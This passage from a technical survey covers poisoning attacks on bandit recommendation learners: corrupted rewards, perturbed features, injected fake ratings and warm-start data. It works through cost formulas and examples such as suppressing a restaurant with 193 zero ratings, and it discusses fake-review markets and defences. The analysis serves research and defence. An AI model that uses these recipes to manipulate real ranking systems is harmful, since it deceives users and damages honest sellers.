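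The attack also had a 100% success rate in simulations against two learners designed to resist corruption, including Lykouris and colleagues' pair of fast and slow copies. This is consistent with those learners' guarantees, which limit the harm in terms of the total change to rewards. Altering the reward model changes every score. In the idealised case, a weight change of size 0.3, about the size used against the fast and slow copies, typically moves each score by a few tenths. The total change to rewards is then proportional to T, so the guarantees allow linear regret.

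This attacker has no live access, but it knows every future reward, which even the omniscient attacker does not. Hosseini and colleagues' defence removes this advantage by shuffling the log before the learner starts. Shuffling only the first half of the rounds greatly reduced the attack's success. The defence works only if the attacker can't predict the new order, and Hosseini and colleagues describe it as partial.

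### Learning about the victim from its choices

In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) consider an attacker that acts while the learner is running but does not see or change rewards. The learner is a contextual bandit that uses a neural network to predict rewards from features of the user and the options. The attacker sees the genuine features and the learner's choices, and in a limited number of rounds it can slightly change the features before the learner chooses.

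The attacker trains its own model to imitate the learner's choices, and retrains it regularly because the learner keeps changing. It uses this model to find alterations that should lead the learner to a bad option. The attacker also runs a bandit algorithm of its own, which learns from experience how to balance effectiveness against the risk of detection.

Telikani and Gandomi tested five learners on three datasets over 5,000 rounds. The table gives the attack success rates for Yelp, a dataset of business reviews.

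| Learner | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Standard, deterministic | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | Standard, deterministic | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS | Standard, randomised | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | Built to resist attacks | 58.2% |
| R-NeuralUCB | Built to resist attacks | 53.4% |

Randomising made the attack less reliable, as expected when the attacker has to act before the pull. The robust learners did better still, but the attacker misled them in more than half of its attempts. Averaged over the three datasets, R-NeuralUCB chose the attacker's target 47% to 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 33% under the best earlier attack.

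With 200 attacked rounds out of 5,000, the learner's regret was 673. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Telikani and Gandomi's analysis, the attacked rounds can account for at most 200 of this. The rest comes from the mistakes the learner would ordinarily make while learning and from any lasting damage to its estimates.

Telikani and Gandomi's theoretical bound guarantees harm only in proportion to the number of attacked rounds, so it doesn't show that a few alterations can permanently control the learner. Their proof also has a weak point, because it assumes the attacker can close the gap between the best arm and the target in rounds where that gap is larger than 2Lε. Here ε is the largest permitted change to a feature, and L limits how fast true rewards vary with the features. If the learner's predictions are accurate, the alterations can move each arm's predicted reward by at most Lε,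 so the learner would still prefer the best arm in exactly those rounds. The attacks probably work in the experiments because a neural network's predictions are more sensitive to small feature changes than true rewards are.

### What each power is worth

The table shows how much each restriction hampers the attacker. The click figures are for the news site with a million visitors, where an attacker who sees every pull and can enter any value needs a total change of about 6.

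| Power removed | Effect on cost or success | Learners covered |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the pulls | Attack needs about K log T / µ² corrupted rounds; on the news site, about 1,550 false values reach the learner | UCB and Thompson sampling; epsilon-greedy at a higher cost; not Exp3 |
| Entering any value | Total change rises from order √(log T) to order log T; about 930 clicks | The lower bound covers UCB; the attack works on any learner with logarithmic regret |
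| Altering the best arm's rewards | Cost grows in proportion to the pulls gained; 1,000 added clicks buy at most about 15,000 showings | UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling |
| Going unnoticed | Attack fails or sets off an alarm if the first recorded reward is high enough; otherwise a total change of order log T still succeeds | UCB and epsilon-greedy with the consistency test |
| Access while the learner runs | Success rate of 90% to 100% for about 80% of prompts, if the attacker knows the order of the log | UCB on real images; epsilon-greedy, explore-then-commit and two robust learners in other tests |
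| Seeing or altering rewards | Success rate of 53% to 79% on Yelp data | Five neural contextual learners, two of them robust |

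## Attackers who can only add fake records

Most of the attackers described so far alter feedback from genuine users. People who manipulate real websites usually add new feedback instead, such as paid reviews or automated clicks.

### How people manipulate reviews and clicks

The best direct evidence comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), for which research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests, although some people belonged to several groups. A seller asks a member to buy the product and leave a five-star review, then refunds the price. Sellers also offered a commission on about 15% of products, averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer buys the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase.

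He et al. followed about 1,500 of these products. After a seller started recruiting, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Amazon deleted about half of the products' reviews, after more than 100 days on average. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter overview by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, compares sellers who recruited just before or during a mass deletion in March 2020 with sellers who recruited at other times, and estimates that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

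Available figures suggest that fake reviews are widespread. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) estimates that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on popular shopping sites are fake. The estimate comes from a model trained on known fake reviews from Facebook groups. Amazon reports that it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024.

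A US rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. The Federal Trade Commission first enforced it publicly in December 2025, when it warned ten companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Warns Companies Over Deceptive Online Review Practices* (2026) notes that the letters also cover fake followers, likes and views. Click fraud is an older problem, and He and colleagues cite earlier research on ad impressions generated by bots and on fake downloads that improve search rankings.

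None of this evidence shows that the target was a bandit learner. Products that bought reviews moved up in Amazon's search results, so the fraud influenced an automated ranking, but He and colleagues don't establish how that ranking works. Zeng and colleagues and *Beyond Reward Suppression* both use fake reviews to motivate their models, but neither cites an attack on a deployed bandit. It is therefore much less clear how often bandits learn from fake records than that such records are common.

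The Amazon evidence also concerns sellers praising their own products, which they have an economic reason to prefer over attacking a rival's. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a fake review of it costs the seller about $19 under the sales tax, PayPal fee and 8% Amazon commission that He and colleagues assume, because most of the refund to the reviewer comes back as revenue from the sale. A fake review of a rival's $25 product costs about $27, because the rival keeps the revenue. Attacking a rival also brings less benefit, since the customers it loses may buy from other sellers instead. But these figures apply only where a convincing review requires a purchase. On a site that accepts reviews from anyone, a fake review of a rival's product costs no more than one of the seller's own.

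### The fake-record model

Zeng and colleagues turn this kind of manipulation into a threat model for bandits. The attacker can add a limited number of records to the learner's history, each with an arm and a reward. Every reward must be valid, such as a click or no click, or a rating from one to five stars. The learner can't tell these records from genuine ones, so each fake record changes the arm's average reward, adds one to its pull count and moves the learner's clock forward by one round.

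An attacker who can only add fake records can't change or delete a genuine reward, so it lacks the standard attacker's main power. But it can add a record for any arm at any time and raise an arm's pull count without the learner pulling it, while the standard attacker has to wait for the learner to pull an arm. It is therefore not a weaker version of the omniscient attacker, and the inclusion condition fails.

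The model fits reviews better than clicks, because a fake visitor to the news site sees only the article the site chooses. To add a record for another article, the attacker would have to forge the report that the visitor's browser sends back.

Zeng and colleagues mainly measure attack cost by adding up the differences between each fake reward and the true mean of its arm. *Beyond Reward Suppression* instead counts the fake records, which is closer to what an attacker pays for.

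The attacker still needs a lot of information. In the attack on UCB, it must know the algorithm, its noise setting σ and the horizon, and it must see every arm's pull count and average reward.

### How fake records suppress an arm

Low fake ratings keep UCB from returning to an arm in two ways. They lower the arm's average, and they shrink its bonus by making the arm look thoroughly tested.

The attack treats each non-target arm as follows, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses.

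1. Wait until the learner has pulled the arm N = log T / δ₀² times.
2. Take the target arm's average, and subtract 3σδ₀ and twice the confidence margin β described earlier. Call the result ℓ.
3. Add N × (arm's average − ℓ) / (ℓ − lowest valid reward) records with the lowest valid reward, which brings the arm's average down to ℓ.

With at least log T / δ₀² records, the arm's bonus can't exceed 3σδ₀ before the horizon. Its index therefore stays below the target's average minus 2β, and with high probability the target's average never falls that far. The learner doesn't pull the arm again, so it collects no genuine rewards that could correct the arm's data.

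Suppose a restaurant app uses UCB with σ = 1/2 and will collect a million ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Customers rate a popular restaurant 0.8 on average and the target 0.6. When the popular restaurant has 100 genuine ratings, the attacker adds 193 fake ratings of 0. This lowers its average from 0.80 to 0.27 and its bonus at the end of the horizon from 0.56 to 0.33. The new average and bonus add up to just under the target's average of 0.6, so the app never recommends the popular restaurant again.

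The table shows how many ratings of 0 the attacker needs, depending on when it starts. It leaves out β, on the assumption that the target's average has settled at 0.6.

| Genuine ratings of the popular restaurant | Fake ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 102 |
| 100 | 193 |
| 1,000 | 719 |
| 10,000 | 4,450 |

A standard attacker restricted to valid values could get the same result by changing 193 genuine ratings to 0 as the app collected them. The fake-record attacker can add all its records at once, without waiting for the app to recommend the restaurant.

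A sudden burst of bad ratings may attract attention, so Zeng and colleagues also describe a version that adds small batches separated by pauses. Each batch is supposed to keep the arm out of use until the next one arrives. That works only if the first batch puts the arm far enough behind the target. Ten ratings of 0 would lower the popular restaurant's average only to 0.73, and the app would soon recommend it again. The published formula for the pause length squares the difference between the two averages, so it gives the same result whether the arm is behind the target or ahead of it by the same amount.

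### What the MovieLens experiment shows about timing

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They drew ten films, converted the ratings to 0 or 1, and used each film's average as its true mean. The target was the least popular of the ten. They ran UCB with σ = 1/2 until it had a million records, including the fake ones, and repeated this 20 times.

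| Attack on UCB | Target's share of selections |
|---|---|
| All fake records for an arm at once | 99.68% |
| Batches of at most ten | 99.68% |
| The same fake records at random times | 0.02% |

The attacker set δ₀ to 0.2, so it let each of the nine other films reach 346 pulls before acting. Those pulls, about 3,100 in total, account for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%. Once the attacker began attacking a film, UCB never selected that film again.

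The attacks at random times used the same number of fake records, with the same values, but had almost no effect. The target received 0.02% of pulls, or about 200, which is roughly what UCB would give an arm with a gap of 0.4 without an attack. Most of the fake records arrived after the better films had collected many genuine ratings, so they hardly changed the averages.

This shows that timing matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs to see the learner's records. An attacker who knew only that early ratings count most could add all its records in the first few days. In the restaurant example, it would need fewer fake ratings after ten genuine ones than after 100. Comparing against this simple strategy, instead of against random times, would better show how much an attacker gains from seeing the learner's counts and averages.

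The theorem behind the attack doesn't cover this experiment. It requires the target's mean to exceed the lowest reward by more than 3β(1), where β(1) is the confidence margin after one pull. With ten arms, σ = 1/2 and a 5% risk of failure, 3β(1) is about 5.4, but rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The attack can still work because it depends on the margin at the moment of attack, which is smaller because the learner has already pulled the target many times.

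In a test on Thompson sampling, Zeng and colleagues report that the algorithm chose the attacker's target 99.99% of the time, with an average of fewer than 18 fake records. This low number depends on the rewards being normally distributed, with no minimum. Under the published rule, the attacker had to push each rival's average below about −1.7, so the fake values must have been lower still, which is impossible with clicks or star ratings.

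### Dilution by genuine feedback

An arm stays suppressed only as long as it receives no genuine feedback. Zeng and colleagues assume that the learner receives genuine rewards only for arms it pulls. But some customers find a restaurant without the app and leave ratings.

Suppose one such rating of the popular restaurant arrives for every 100 records, or 10,000 over the horizon. The 193 fake ratings then have little effect, and the restaurant's average returns to about 0.79. The attacker would need about 4,500 fake ratings to keep the restaurant suppressed to the end, and about ten times as many if there were ten times as many records. The number of fake ratings needed is therefore no longer sublinear in the number of records, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge.

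A learner can also create this effect itself by continuing to explore. Epsilon-greedy with two arms and a constant exploration rate of 0.1 recommends the popular restaurant in about 50,000 of a million rounds, however bad its record looks. Offsetting those ratings takes at least 16,700 fake ones. Zuo's defence uses this idea. If the exploration rate instead shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the restaurant gets only about log T extra ratings, and the attack still needs few fake ones. Zeng and colleagues prove more generally that a sublinear number of fake ratings is enough to attack a learner if it pulls an arm only a sublinear number of times while that arm's average is behind.

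The Amazon data are consistent with dilution. Sellers' average ratings began to fall about two weeks after recruiting started. Deletions took more than three months on average, so they probably explain little of the early decline. After recruiting stopped, weekly ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, according to He and colleagues, and the share of one-star reviews rose.

Zeng and colleagues list further limits. Their learner accepts every record without filtering or auditing. The model leaves out user identities, the risk of detection, and bandits that use information about each user. Real platforms filter records, so the experiments show what could happen on an undefended site.

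### Records planted before the learner starts

Many learners start with historical data, which is known as a warm start. *Beyond Reward Suppression* studies an attacker who can add fake records to that data but loses access once the learner is deployed. The attacker can't correct anything later, so the fake records must keep their effect despite all the genuine feedback the learner then receives.

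The hardest case is a target whose mean is close to the lowest possible reward. The experiments use the film *Glitter*, which 11 of 669 users (1.6%) rated positively. An attacker who added only bad ratings for rival films would have to add enough to shrink each rival's bonus below *Glitter*'s tiny index. For nine rivals and a million records, that takes about 480,000 ratings of 0. In the simulations, an online attacker who changed every rival's reward to 0 did no better, and UCB still chose other films in nearly half the rounds.

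Adding good ratings for the target makes the attack much easier. If the attacker raises the target's average by ρ, the attack can succeed even with larger bonuses on the rival arms.

- **Promotion.** About T genuine ratings will dilute the good ones, so keeping the average up by ρ takes about Tρ / R fake ratings, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest valid reward.
- **Suppression.** A rival with an average near the minimum stays out of use if its bonus is below ρ, which takes 9σ² log T / ρ² records for each of the K − 1 rivals.

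Raising ρ by 1% increases the promotion cost by 1% and reduces the suppression cost by about 2%. The total is therefore lowest when the attacker spends twice as much on promotion as on suppression. That minimum is

3 × (9σ²(K − 1)T² log T / 4R²)^(1/3),

which grows like T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). *Beyond Reward Suppression* proves that for targets this close to the bottom and long horizons, no attack that makes UCB choose the target in every round can do substantially better. It also proves that an attack with the lowest possible cost must spend about two-thirds of its fake records on the target. For Thompson sampling, the paper's attack has the same split. For epsilon-greedy the split is even, because bad ratings can't reduce exploration on a fixed schedule.

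This brings the theory closer to real fraud, in which sellers mostly buy praise for their own products. But an attacker who only adds praise needs a number of fake records that grows in proportion to T. To get below linear growth, the attacker also needs to make the rival arms look bad. On the news site, where visitors click article A 30% of the time and B 10%, fake clicks would have to make up about 22% of B's records to keep its average level with A's. If the site shows B to nearly everyone, that is about 222,000 of a million records.

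### Sublinear does not mean cheap

With ten arms, σ = 1/2, a reward range of 1 and a million records, the formula gives about 123,600 fake records, or 12% of the total. About 82,400 of them promote the target, and each of the nine rivals gets about 4,600. The formula keeps only the largest terms, so the paper's exact recipe, with five genuine records per arm, gives slightly more, between 126,000 and 127,000.

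The share does shrink as the horizon grows, but slowly.

| Total records | Fake records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 124,000 | 12% |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 2.9% |
| 10 billion | 68 million | 0.7% |

The share falls below 1% only at about three billion records. The number of fake records provably grows sublinearly, but the 12% share matters more to a site with a million records.

Whether an attacker could reach 12% depends on the price of a fake record. If each one required a purchase like those in the $25 example, the attack would cost about $2.7 million. Automated clicks are presumably far cheaper. A 12% share is within the range that the Department for Business and Trade estimates for fake reviews in some product categories, but those reviews come from many competing sellers rather than a single attacker coordinating them.

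An attacker who knows the target's mean can need far fewer fake records when that mean is higher. If the true mean is 0.5, about 1,200 ratings of 0, spread over the nine rivals, would be enough. But with only five genuine ratings of the target, the attacker can't rule out a mean near 0. To allow for that possibility, an attacker following the paper's recipe still needs about 126,000 fake records, roughly a hundred times as many. Under the standard protocol, an attacker who doesn't know the means needs hardly any more corruption than one who does, because it can watch the genuine rewards and adjust.

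### From fake accounts to an attack budget

A defender is more likely to have an estimate of the number of fake accounts than of the total change to rewards. Suppose the site limits how many records each account can add, so that 200 accounts with at most five ratings each can add m = 1,000. If an arm has n genuine records, m fake ones change its average by

m / (n + m) × (average of the fake rewards − average of the genuine rewards).

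The second factor can't exceed the reward range, so the shift is at most m / (n + m) of that range. New arms are the most exposed because they have few genuine records. With m = 1,000, the maximum shift is 91% of the range for an arm with 100 genuine records, 9% for one with 10,000 and 1% for one with 100,000.

The direction of the attack also matters, because fake criticism can lower a good product's average rating more than fake praise can raise it. If the genuine reviews average 4.3 stars and 15% of all reviews are fake, five-star fakes can raise the average by only about 0.1, while one-star fakes can lower it by about 0.5.

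The standard regret bounds don't hold with m substituted for the attack budget C, because they assume that the attacker changes rewards but not pull counts, and fake records change both. Suppose the news site has shown article A to ten visitors and by bad luck none of them clicked, which happens about 3% of the time. UCB would normally try A again because A's bonus is large. The attacker adds about 3,100 fake records of visitors who saw A and didn't click. A's average remains 0, but its bonus now stays below 0.10 until the end of the horizon. B's average has settled at 0.10, so the site never shows A again.

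The attack cost in this example depends entirely on the measure:

- The total change to genuine rewards is 0.
- The total difference from A's true mean is about 930.
- The number of fake records is about 3,100.

A defender who entered the first figure as C would conclude that there had been no attack.

Some learners do allow a safe translation, but it takes a new argument. Take successive elimination with wide radius, the learner that widens each arm's confidence interval by C/N to allow for an attack. Let N = n + m be the number of records the learner sees for an arm, with rewards between 0 and 1. Chance can move the genuine average by at most √(L/n), where L = log(2KT/δ), with the same probability as before. Genuine records make up only n/N of the total, so their contribution to the error is at most (n/N) × √(L/n), which is never more than √(L/N). The fake records contribute at most m/N.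 The recorded average is therefore within

√(L/N) + m/N

of the true mean, which is exactly the learner's interval with C = m.

The translation works if the learner calculates each arm's interval from that arm's own record count and drops an arm only when its interval lies entirely below another's. Fake records make the counts unequal, so a learner that assumed equal counts could drop the best arm. With both changes, the earlier limit still applies. On the news site, 1,000 fake records would lead to a loss of at most about 8,400 clicks in a million rounds, including those the learner loses to chance. UCB makes no allowance for fake records, and it isn't protected even when m is known.

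The translated bound is also of little use for very large attacks. With ten arms and 124,000 fake records, the attack term KC is 1.24 million, more than the site could lose in a million rounds.
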